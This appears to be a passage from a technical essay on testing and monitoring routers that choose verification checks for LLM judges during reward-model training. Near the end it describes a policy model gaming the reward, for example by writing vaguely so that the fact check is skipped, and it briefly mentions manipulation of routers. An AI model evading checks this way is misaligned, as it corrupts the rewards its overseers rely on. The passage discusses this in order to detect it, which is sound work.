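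Topic may be a less useful feature than whether the judge can reach a verdict just by reading the text or has to work it out. JEV and GPT-6 both scored 99% to 100% on RewardBench's code-repair pairs, where the bugs are visible. JEV fell 21.4 points behind on problems from LiveCodeBench, where a judge has to trace what the program does. Both sets are requests for code, but a code check has much to correct only on the LiveCodeBench problems. Length mattered less. Within RewardBench and HaluEval, a benchmark of factual errors, the gap between the two judges was nearly the same for the shortest third of items as for the longest.

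In *VDAR-Router* (2026), a language model lists the capabilities a query requires and the level of each, and the router looks up earlier queries with similar requirements rather than similar wording. A router that chooses checks could do the same with a description of what verifying the answer requires.

### Edits that should change the choice

A developer can test what a router responds to by changing one feature that alters which checks are needed and seeing whether the router's choice changes to match. The running example gives a small set of such edits.

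| Prompt | Fact check needed? | Constraint check needed? |
|---|---|---|
| "Write a bio of Qomolangma within 100 words" | Yes | Yes |
| "Write a bio of Qomolangma" | Yes | No |
| "Write a bio of Velloran, an invented mountain, within 100 words" | No | Yes |
| "Write a bio of Velloran, an invented mountain" | No | No |
| "Write a bio of the highest mountain within 100 miles of Lukla" | Yes | No |

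A router that associates the word "bio" with facts will keep the fact check in all five rows. The prompt has to state that Velloran is invented. Otherwise the router could reasonably select the fact check, because a response that gave an unknown mountain a precise height ought to lose points. The last row keeps "within 100" but removes the length limit, so it catches a router that reacts to the phrase. (Lukla is a town in Nepal near Qomolangma.)

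*Ask, Relax, or Act?* (2026) uses the same principle to test how language models handle preferences. It builds 540 pairs of tasks that match on selected surface features but differ in whether the model needs to intervene, so a rule based on those features alone can't tell them apart. *RealControlBench* (2026) includes requests that an agent can't carry out because a tool or a detail is missing. The test then supplies it, and the agent should switch to calling the tool. The equivalent for a router would be to add unit tests to a coding prompt that had none.

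If the router reads responses, the developer has to edit the responses too. With the original prompt, correcting the height in answer A should remove the need for the fact check. Cutting A to 96 words while keeping the wrong height should remove the need for the constraint check. The right choice of checks also depends on the base score, so the developer can confirm whether that choice changed by running every check on the edited pair.

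A simple measure is the share of edits after which the router drops the check it no longer needs and keeps its other choices the same. A router that always runs both checks or never runs any scores zero. If a router succeeds on 40 of 50 edits, its true rate is probably between 67% and 89%. Rerunning the router on the unedited prompts shows how often its choice changes by chance. Edits that should not change the choice, such as rewording, test a separate property.

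For a trained router, the developer should record the probabilities as well as the choices. With the 4% threshold worked out earlier for the constraint check, deleting the word limit might lower the probability from 60% to 5%, but the router would still run the check. In that case the router has responded to the limit, and the problem is the threshold or the calibration.

A prompted router also responds to how the catalogue describes each check. *Diagnosing Tool-Selection Reasoning in LLM Agents with Canary Tools* (Anand and Chattaraj, 2026) gave eight models copies of ordinary tools with different kinds of flaws. The six larger models used copies with exaggerated descriptions, such as "research-grade", in 21.6% of the tasks that included one, compared with 0.9% for copies marked as outdated. In one run, GPT-4.1 used an exaggerated copy to convert five miles to kilometres. A developer can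 test a router the same way, by exaggerating one check's description and counting the extra calls.

### Removing features from a trained router

Feature ablation measures how much a trained router gains from each kind of input. The developer trains one router on all the features and another without one group of them, such as the responses, the difference between them or the scorer's uncertainty. The drop in net value on new pairs shows what that group contributed. Retraining is more reliable than blanking out part of the input to the finished router, because the blanked inputs would be unlike any it was trained on.

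Removing features one at a time can understate their value when they overlap. Topic and "request for code" carry much of the same information, so removing either may reduce performance only slightly, even if removing both reduces it a lot. The developer should therefore also try removing related features together.

A router trained with only the source dataset's name as input is also a useful baseline. If it performs as well as the full router, the full router has probably learned little beyond the source, as Wang and colleagues found with commercial routers. Testing on a dataset left out of training shows whether the other features still help when the source is unfamiliar.

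### Why the router's own explanation is weak evidence

A prompted router's explanation of why it chose a check is easy to request but may not be accurate. RewardAgent's router returns only identifiers, so any explanation would be written after the choice. The model can write a plausible one from the prompt and the chosen check, regardless of what determined the choice.

Direct tests of routers' explanations are lacking, but judges' explanations are often poor even when the verdict is right. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, had a separate model test whether the explanation for a correct verdict identified the relevant error or criterion. On difficult pairs, 83.3% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's explanations passed, compared with 44.4% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's. Asking for a confidence rating may not help either. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026),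 the stated confidence of five of six models did not usefully indicate whether their answers were right.

A model's internal state can be a better guide to whether it needs a tool than its written reasoning. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) describes a linear classifier that predicts this need from the internal state before the model writes anything. Using the prediction to steer the model cut tool calls by 38% and accuracy by 1.7%. The paper also tested prompting methods, including asking the model to reason first, and the best of these cut calls by only 4.2% at similar accuracy.

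An explanation is still useful as a hypothesis to test. If the router's explanation for choosing the constraint check is the 100-word limit, the developer can delete the limit and run the router again. If the router still selects the check, something else must also have influenced the choice.

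## Testing routers against each other and under changed inputs

No published study appears to compare a rule, a prompted router and a trained router on the same verification checks. Peng and colleagues compared a prompted router with a rule, and Hu and colleagues compared trained routers with fixed sets of checks. RLAR compared a prompted system with a rule, but the two had different checks available. Developers who want to know which kind of router suits their catalogue have to compare all three themselves.

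### A fair comparison

Comparing routers takes little computation, because the developer can use the saved results from the headroom measurement to look up the verdict that each router's choice would have produced. The developer should test all the routers on the same pairs, with the same catalogue and the same rule for combining check results.

If two systems differ in both their routers and their combining rules, the developer can test all four combinations. The router's effect is then the difference between the two routers' results, averaged over the two rules. Hu and colleagues use a general version of this method, called Shapley averaging. They also handle missing results, such as a search that times out, by computing the best and worst cases. If the same router does better whether the missing verdicts count as right or wrong, they don't change which router comes out ahead.

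The labelled pairs need to be split into training, calibration and final test sets. Writing text patterns, rewording a router's prompt and adjusting a classifier's threshold are all forms of tuning, so none of them should use the test pairs.

The same applies to picking the best fixed set. In *False Floors*, Bhatti and Vaddina (2026) tested routers that choose a language model for each request to reduce harmful responses, using categories of request that were absent from training. With five models to choose from, the router's rate of harmful responses was 7.3 points higher than that of the best fixed model picked on the test data, but 2.4 points lower than that of the best one picked on the training data. In practice, a developer can use only the second baseline. Picking the baseline on test data made a difference of 4.5 to 11.3 points for unfamiliar categories, but only 0.3 to 3 points when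 the test requests resembled the training requests. Two checks allow only four fixed sets, so the bias should be smaller than with a large pool of models, but picking the set on training data avoids it with no extra work.

### What to measure

Let $S_i$ be the set of checks the router runs on pair $i$. Let $s_{ij}$ be 1 if that set includes check $j$, and $\ell_{ij}$ be 1 if the label says the pair needs it. For each check,

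$$\text{precision}_j = \frac{\sum_i s_{ij}\,\ell_{ij}}{\sum_i s_{ij}} \qquad \text{recall}_j = \frac{\sum_i s_{ij}\,\ell_{ij}}{\sum_i \ell_{ij}}$$

Precision is the share of the router's calls that were needed, and recall is the share of needed calls that it made. The other measures describe the whole system. With $z_i$, $c_i$ and $u_i$ as in the headroom formula, accuracy $A$ and average cost $C$ are

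$$A = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i z_i(S_i) \qquad C = c_{\text{router}} + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i c_i(S_i)$$

and the value lost against oracle selection is

$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \left[\max_S u_i(S) - u_i(S_i)\right] + \lambda\, c_{\text{router}}$$

The developer can also compute $L$ for a fixed set of checks, leaving out the router's cost. The router is worth having if its loss is smaller than the fixed set's. In the earlier accuracy example, oracle selection got 800 pairs right, the router got 770, and always running the fact check got 760. Ignoring cost, the router's loss was 3 percentage points and the fixed set's was 4.

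Shihab and colleagues also report the recovered fraction, which is the router's gain divided by the oracle's gain over the same baseline. Here it is 1/4. They treat it as a secondary measure because it is unstable when the oracle's gain is small. If the oracle gained only half a percentage point on 1,000 pairs, which is five pairs, one more correct verdict from the router would raise the fraction by 20 percentage points.

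### Good labels, no better verdicts

Precision and recall can be high while accuracy doesn't improve. Suppose 400 of 1,000 pairs have the topic label "factual", and the base score gets 700 of the 1,000 right. The numbers in the table are invented.

| Router | Precision on topic labels | Recall on topic labels | Fact checks run | Verdicts corrected | Verdicts spoiled | Pairs right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
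| None | n/a | n/a | 0 | 0 | 0 | 700 |
| Follows the topic | 95% | 95% | 400 | 30 | 30 | 700 |
| More selective | 90% | 22.5% | 100 | 24 | 4 | 720 |

The router that follows the topic reproduces the labels almost perfectly, but its fact checks cost \$8 at the earlier price and don't increase the number of correct verdicts. The selective router gets 20 more verdicts right, even though it misses most of the factual pairs.

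Labels that record whether a check corrected the verdict are better, but they give a 0 both to a check that changed nothing and to one that made a correct verdict wrong. Two routers could each make 100 calls, 60 of which correct a verdict, and have the same precision and recall. If the other 40 calls change nothing for the first router but make correct verdicts wrong for the second, the first has a net gain of 60 correctly judged pairs and the second has a net gain of 20.

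*The Coverage Illusion* (2026) reports on a document-retrieval router that chose among five search workflows. Handwritten rules picked the labelled workflow 38.4% of the time, nearly twice the 20% expected from guessing, but their outcome score was 4.202, below the 4.258 from always using one particular workflow. In *Lightweight Query Routing for Adaptive RAG*, Bansal and Agarwal (2026) scored 15 combinations of classifiers and features on how well they identified queries as factual, reasoning or summarisation. Word frequencies beat sentence embeddings by 3.1 points of macro-F1, which averages a combined measure of precision and recall over the three query types. This result doesn't show that either kind of feature would lead to better answers.

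### How many pairs the test needs

When two routers face the same pairs, only the pairs on which exactly one of them gives the right verdict can separate them. If $p_d$ is the share of such pairs and $\delta$ is the true gain in accuracy, the number of pairs needed is approximately

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\beta})^2 \, p_d}{\delta^2}$$

For a two-sided test at the 5% level, $z_{\alpha/2}$ is 1.96. For an 80% chance of detecting the gain, $z_{\beta}$ is 0.84. If the routers lead to different outcomes on 5% of pairs and the true gain is one point,

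$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 0.05}{0.01^2} \approx 3{,}900$$

In the accuracy example, which has these proportions, the router prevented 30 errors but missed 20 corrections compared with always running the fact check, so the outcomes differed on 50 of 1,000 pairs. McNemar's test, which Shihab and colleagues recommend, gives the probability that a fair coin would split 50 cases at least as unevenly as 30 to 20. That probability is about 20%, so 1,000 pairs are too few to establish the gain. RouteAudit's 1,319 problems would also be too few, even without its correction for hundreds of comparisons.

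Running both checks on 3,900 pairs costs about \$94 at the earlier prices, so reliable preference labels will probably cost more. Detecting a gain of two points would take about 980 pairs, and detecting a gain of half a point would take about 15,700, if the 5% stayed the same.

The 5% is plausible, but the actual figure has to come from pilot data. In *The Routing Plateau*, strong routers that choose between language models picked different models on 15% to 44% of queries in one benchmark. In about 16% of those cases, the choice changed whether the answer was right. Two routers that disagreed on 30% of queries would therefore have different outcomes on roughly 5%. Most of these differences cancel out. Across the five benchmarks, some pairs of routers disagreed on as many as 70% of queries, but the typical gap in accuracy was only 0.3 to 0.6 points.

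Using saved check results also keeps the required sample small. If each router ran the checks afresh, some verdicts would differ by chance. In Lee's study, one model answered 249 of 294 questions correctly on one run and 252 on an identical second run, a difference of one percentage point. If such noise raised $p_d$ from 5% to 10%, the test would need about 7,800 pairs. The developer should still repeat the final comparison with a second set of check results, in case the winner came out ahead by chance on the first set.

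### Indirect evidence on prompting and training

Text classification gives some indirect evidence on whether a trained router should beat a prompted one. A prompted router is like a large model that classifies text from a description of the categories (*zero-shot* classification), while a trained router is like a small model fine-tuned on labelled examples.

In *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026) measured how many labels a trained model needs to overtake JEV, the commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text. They gave every system the same options on five public datasets. DeBERTa, a small encoder, overtook JEV with 100 to 250 labels on hate speech, but needed 2,500 to 5,000 on HWU64, a set of user requests sorted by intent. On CLINC150, a similar set, it didn't clearly overtake JEV even with all the training data.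 A 4-billion-parameter language model with a small trained adapter overtook JEV on every dataset with at most 2,500 labels, although its lead on CLINC150 was marginal.

Running both checks on 2,500 pairs would cost about \$60, so a trained router could be affordable at this scale. But only a minority of those pairs would be positive examples for any one check, so training the router may require more pairs.

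Other studies mostly favour fine-tuning when labels are available:

- *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026) reports that fine-tuned encoders matched and often beat prompted language models, at a tenth to a hundredth of the cost and delay.
- In *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (2026), small fine-tuned models beat zero-shot models 100 to 6,000 times larger at classifying texts about political events.
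- *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (2025) has mixed results. Most zero-shot models matched or beat a fine-tuned encoder on sentiment, while fine-tuned encoders beat most of them on genre and topic.

The South Slavic study attributes the difference to the specific guidelines behind genre and topic labels, which a model can learn from examples. Labels for checks are even more specific because they depend on the errors of one base score, so I expect training to help. However, they are harder for either kind of router to predict than hate speech labels. A reader can usually tell from a post whether it is hateful, but the text of a pair may not show whether a fact check would correct the verdict.

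Few studies of routing between language models directly compare prompting with training. *Towards Fair and Comprehensive Evaluation of Routers in Collaborative LLM Systems* (2026) tested a router that relies on a model's assessment of its own ability. On a scale where guessing scores 50, it scored 50.0 on familiar data and 50.5 on unfamiliar data. This is evidence against asking a judge whether it needs help, but it is only weak evidence about prompts that describe each check. *RouterWorld* includes both a prompted and a fine-tuned language model as routers, but the fine-tuned one is three times as large, so a difference between them couldn't be attributed to training alone.

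### Start with nearest neighbours

Researchers have better evidence on how complex a trained router should be. A *nearest-neighbour* router stores labelled examples, finds those most similar to a new input and picks the option that worked best on them. *The Routing Plateau* ranks this method in the top two of 21 methods on all five of its benchmarks. When the researchers used ten times as much training data and a larger encoder, the nearest-neighbour router matched the average accuracy of eight fine-tuned routers (69.38%).

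In *Rethinking Predictive LLM Routing*, Li (2025) trained routers on one dataset and tested them on others. The scores below, out of 100, measure how well each router traded performance against cost. The times are for routing every example in RouterBench, a benchmark for routing between language models.

| Router | Familiar data | Unfamiliar data | Loss | Routing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours (100) | 76.54 | 73.91 | 2.63 | 66 s |
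| Linear | 77.03 | 73.70 | 3.33 | 85 s |
| Linear matrix factorisation | 76.63 | 69.96 | 6.67 | 96 s |
| Small neural network | 76.45 | 72.23 | 4.22 | 116 s |
| Graph network (100) | 76.20 | 72.38 | 3.82 | 872 s |
| Attention network (100) | 76.71 | 72.19 | 4.52 | 883 s |

Li contrasts the loss of 2.63 points with 6.67 for "complex methods", but the 6.67 belongs to a linear model. The nearest-neighbour router also leads the plain linear one by only 0.2 points on unfamiliar data. The table is good evidence that the graph and attention networks weren't worth their longer running time. They took more than seven times as long as any simpler method, even though they ran on GPUs and the simpler methods ran on ordinary processors.

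The method is easy to adapt to checks. The developer embeds each labelled pair and stores the effect $d_{ij}$ of every check on it (1 for a correction, −1 for a spoiled verdict, 0 otherwise). For a new pair, the router averages the effects over the set $N$ of its $k$ nearest neighbours:

$$\hat{d}_j = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i \in N} d_{ij}$$

It runs check $j$ if this average exceeds the threshold $c_j / V$ from the section on training. Suppose a check corrected the verdict on 12 of the 100 nearest pairs and made it wrong on 3. The average is 9%, which is above the 4% threshold for the constraint check but below the 20% threshold for the fact check. Ten neighbours would be too few, because they would include only about one correction. Nobody has published a test of this router on checks, but any more complex router should have to outperform it.

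### Changes that should leave the choice alone

A router should choose the same checks when a user rewords a request without changing its meaning. The developer can measure the share of reworded prompts on which the chosen set stays the same. A router that always runs every check scores 100%, so this test is informative only if the developer also tests edits that should change the choice.

*RouterArena* (2025), a platform for comparing routers that choose between language models, also tests them on reworded queries. GPT-4o is told to make extreme changes to 420 queries by paraphrasing, changing the grammar, swapping synonyms and adding typos. To use this test on a router that chooses checks, a developer would need to confirm that every rewrite keeps the original demands, because the router should stop selecting the constraint check if a paraphrase drops "within 100 words".

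*OrcaRouter* (Bao, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a company report on one commercial router, says that RouterArena gave the router a robustness score of only 22.62 and that its choice changed on 16.7% of paraphrased prompts. The report doesn't explain how these two figures fit together. The changes came mostly from near-ties, where a small change in the embedding put a different model on top. When the top two scores were within 0.02, Bao and colleagues had the router pick the model with the better average on the training data. This cut the changed choices to 2.4% but lowered the benchmark score by about 0.86 points, roughly half of the router's gain over the best fixed model (72.08 against 70.31).

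Near-ties matter less when the options are equally good, because either choice leads to a similar result. So a developer should also count how often a rewording changes the final verdict. In training, a changed verdict matters more than a changed list of checks, because the verdict determines the reward.

The layout of a router's input can matter more than its wording. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) describes a trained router that reads a language model's internal state. Its accuracy was largely stable under small wording changes but dropped when the question came first in the prompt. A developer who moves the catalogue or the responses within a router's prompt should run the full test again.

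Translation is a harder version of the same test. A pattern that looks for "within" and "words" won't match "en 100 palabras como máximo". A prompted router will probably recognise the Spanish phrase as a length limit, but the check it selects may still fail in some languages. Chinese, for example, doesn't put spaces between words, so a Python function that splits text at spaces could count a whole Chinese bio as one word. The developer has to test the router and the check separately in each language.

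Lee found that language had only a small effect on which model to choose. On questions in Korean, English and Hindi, choosing by a table of task type and language improved only two more questions than choosing by a table of task type alone. Each combination of task and language had 14 questions, though, and a word-counting program can fail on a foreign writing system in a way that models don't.

### Mixed requests, new prompts and new checks

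A mixed request needs several checks, as in "Write a bio of Qomolangma within 100 words, then a Python function that converts its height to feet". The developer can build a test set by joining prompts that each need one check, then running every check in the catalogue on the responses to confirm which ones help. Measuring recall for each check will show whether a router stops after finding the first demand.

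The usual way to test a router on a new kind of prompt is to leave a whole dataset out of training. *LLM Router* (2026) reports that one router's accuracy fell by only 0.74 points when it was trained on science and technology questions and tested on humanities and social sciences, but by 11.43 points when the training data contained no questions from HLE, a very hard exam. A test on a neighbouring subject can therefore make a router look more robust than it is. BayesianRouter also lost nearly all of its advantage on unfamiliar data.

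Sometimes the prompts stay the same in kind, but more of them need a check. Suppose a fact check corrected 10% of verdicts in the training data and would correct 40% of those in use. If the pairs that need it still look the same, the developer can correct the classifier's output by multiplying its odds by the change in the overall odds:

$$\frac{0.40/0.60}{0.10/0.90} = 6$$

An output of 15% has odds of 0.15/0.85, or 0.18. Multiplying the odds by 6 gives 1.06, which is a probability of 51%. Without this correction, the output would fall below the 20% threshold and the router would skip a check that was well worth running.

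Iqbal and colleagues simulated shifts of this kind by resampling their test sets. Over 2,000 shifts, JEV's calibration and thresholds worsened on average by at most one point more than DeBERTa's on any dataset, so neither prompting nor training had a large advantage. A method that estimates the new frequencies without labels reduced JEV's calibration error by 2.7 and 1.8 points on the two datasets where it was worst, and had no significant effect on the other three. Recalibrating on labelled examples reduced the error much further.

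Adding a check to the catalogue is easiest with a rule or a prompted router, because the developer only writes a new condition or description. A nearest-neighbour router needs the new check's results on its stored pairs, and a classifier also needs a new output. The old labels may also change, because an existing check is no longer worth calling on pairs where the new one corrects the same verdicts at a lower price.

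An online router can learn about a new option by trying it. In *ParetoBandit* (Taberner-Miller, 2026), a router with three language models took about 142 requests to start using a fourth appropriately, after a short period in which it had to try the new model. That router received a quality score for every answer. A router that chooses checks would need reliable verdict labels to learn as quickly, and such labels are scarce during training.

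The table lists the repairs each kind of router is likely to need after a failure. They are inferred from how the routers work, because no published study has tested any of these repairs on verification checks.

| Change | Rule | Prompted router | Trained router |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | More patterns, or stored labels | Clearer conditions of use | Reworded prompts in the training data |
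| Another language | Patterns in that language | Perhaps nothing | A multilingual encoder and labelled pairs |
| Mixed request | A separate trigger for each check | A yes-or-no answer for each check | One output per check and mixed examples |
| New kind of prompt | A new rule | A revised description | New labelled pairs and recalibration |
| New check | A new condition | A new description | The check's results on labelled pairs |

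*Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* identifies deliberate manipulation of routers as another concern, so a developer whose system accepts prompts from the public should test for it too.

### Monitoring the router during training

Good results on a fixed test set may not last once a policy model trains on the rewards. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) studied this with verifiers for maths answers. On one dataset, replacing rules with language models raised the share of correct answers that the verifier accepted from 84% to 92%. But higher accuracy didn't always lead to better training, and some verifiers fine-tuned to be more accurate were easier for the policy model to exploit.

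Routers that read responses have a similar weakness, because the policy model writes their input. Suppose a router runs the fact check when a response contains names, dates or numbers. Early in training, the policy model gives a height for Qomolangma and loses points when the height is wrong. If it learns to write "one of the world's great peaks" instead, the router runs the check less often. A router that runs the check when responses disagree will also skip it if all the responses converge on the same wrong height.

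The developer should record how often each check runs at every stage of training, separately for each type of prompt. A falling rate isn't necessarily bad, since the constraint check may run less often because fewer pairs differ in whether they obey the limit, and that could mean the policy model has learned to obey it.

To help distinguish these cases, the developer can regularly run every check on a random sample of, say, 500 new response pairs, including pairs where the router would have run none. At the earlier prices this costs \$12. Most skipped checks won't change the winner, so people need to look only at the pairs where one would. If 15 of the 500 pairs have missed checks, the true rate is probably between 1.7% and 4.9%. A falling call rate is reassuring if the rate of missed checks stays low, but if that rate rises, the router needs new labelled pairs from the current policy model.

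If the fact check covers only points where the two responses disagree, as RewardAgent's does, the sample can't catch errors that both responses share. A few responses should therefore have every claim checked. Counting the checkable claims in each response would also show whether the policy model is avoiding errors by becoming vague.

It also helps to rerun the router on pairs saved from the start of training. If its choices on those pairs change, the router itself has changed. This can happen with a prompted router on a hosted service because, as Taberner-Miller notes, providers sometimes update their models without notice. If its choices stay the same, a change in the call rate must come from the new prompts or responses.

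Costs can drift too, for instance when responses grow longer and contain more claims to look up. Taberner-Miller's router adjusts its weight on cost after every request. With a spending limit $B$ and a running average cost $\bar{c}_t$, the update is

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + 0.05\left(\frac{\bar{c}_t}{B} - 1\right)$$

with limits that keep $\lambda$ between 0 and 5. Spending 20% over the limit raises $\lambda$ by 0.01 per request until the router chooses cheaper options. The system kept within 0.4% of its budget in tests on language-model routing. In reward modelling, the same adjustment would make the reward change during training, because a response that received a fact check early on might not receive one later. Holding $\lambda$ constant within each stage of training, and changing it only between stages, would make it easier to tell a better policy model from a more lenient reward.
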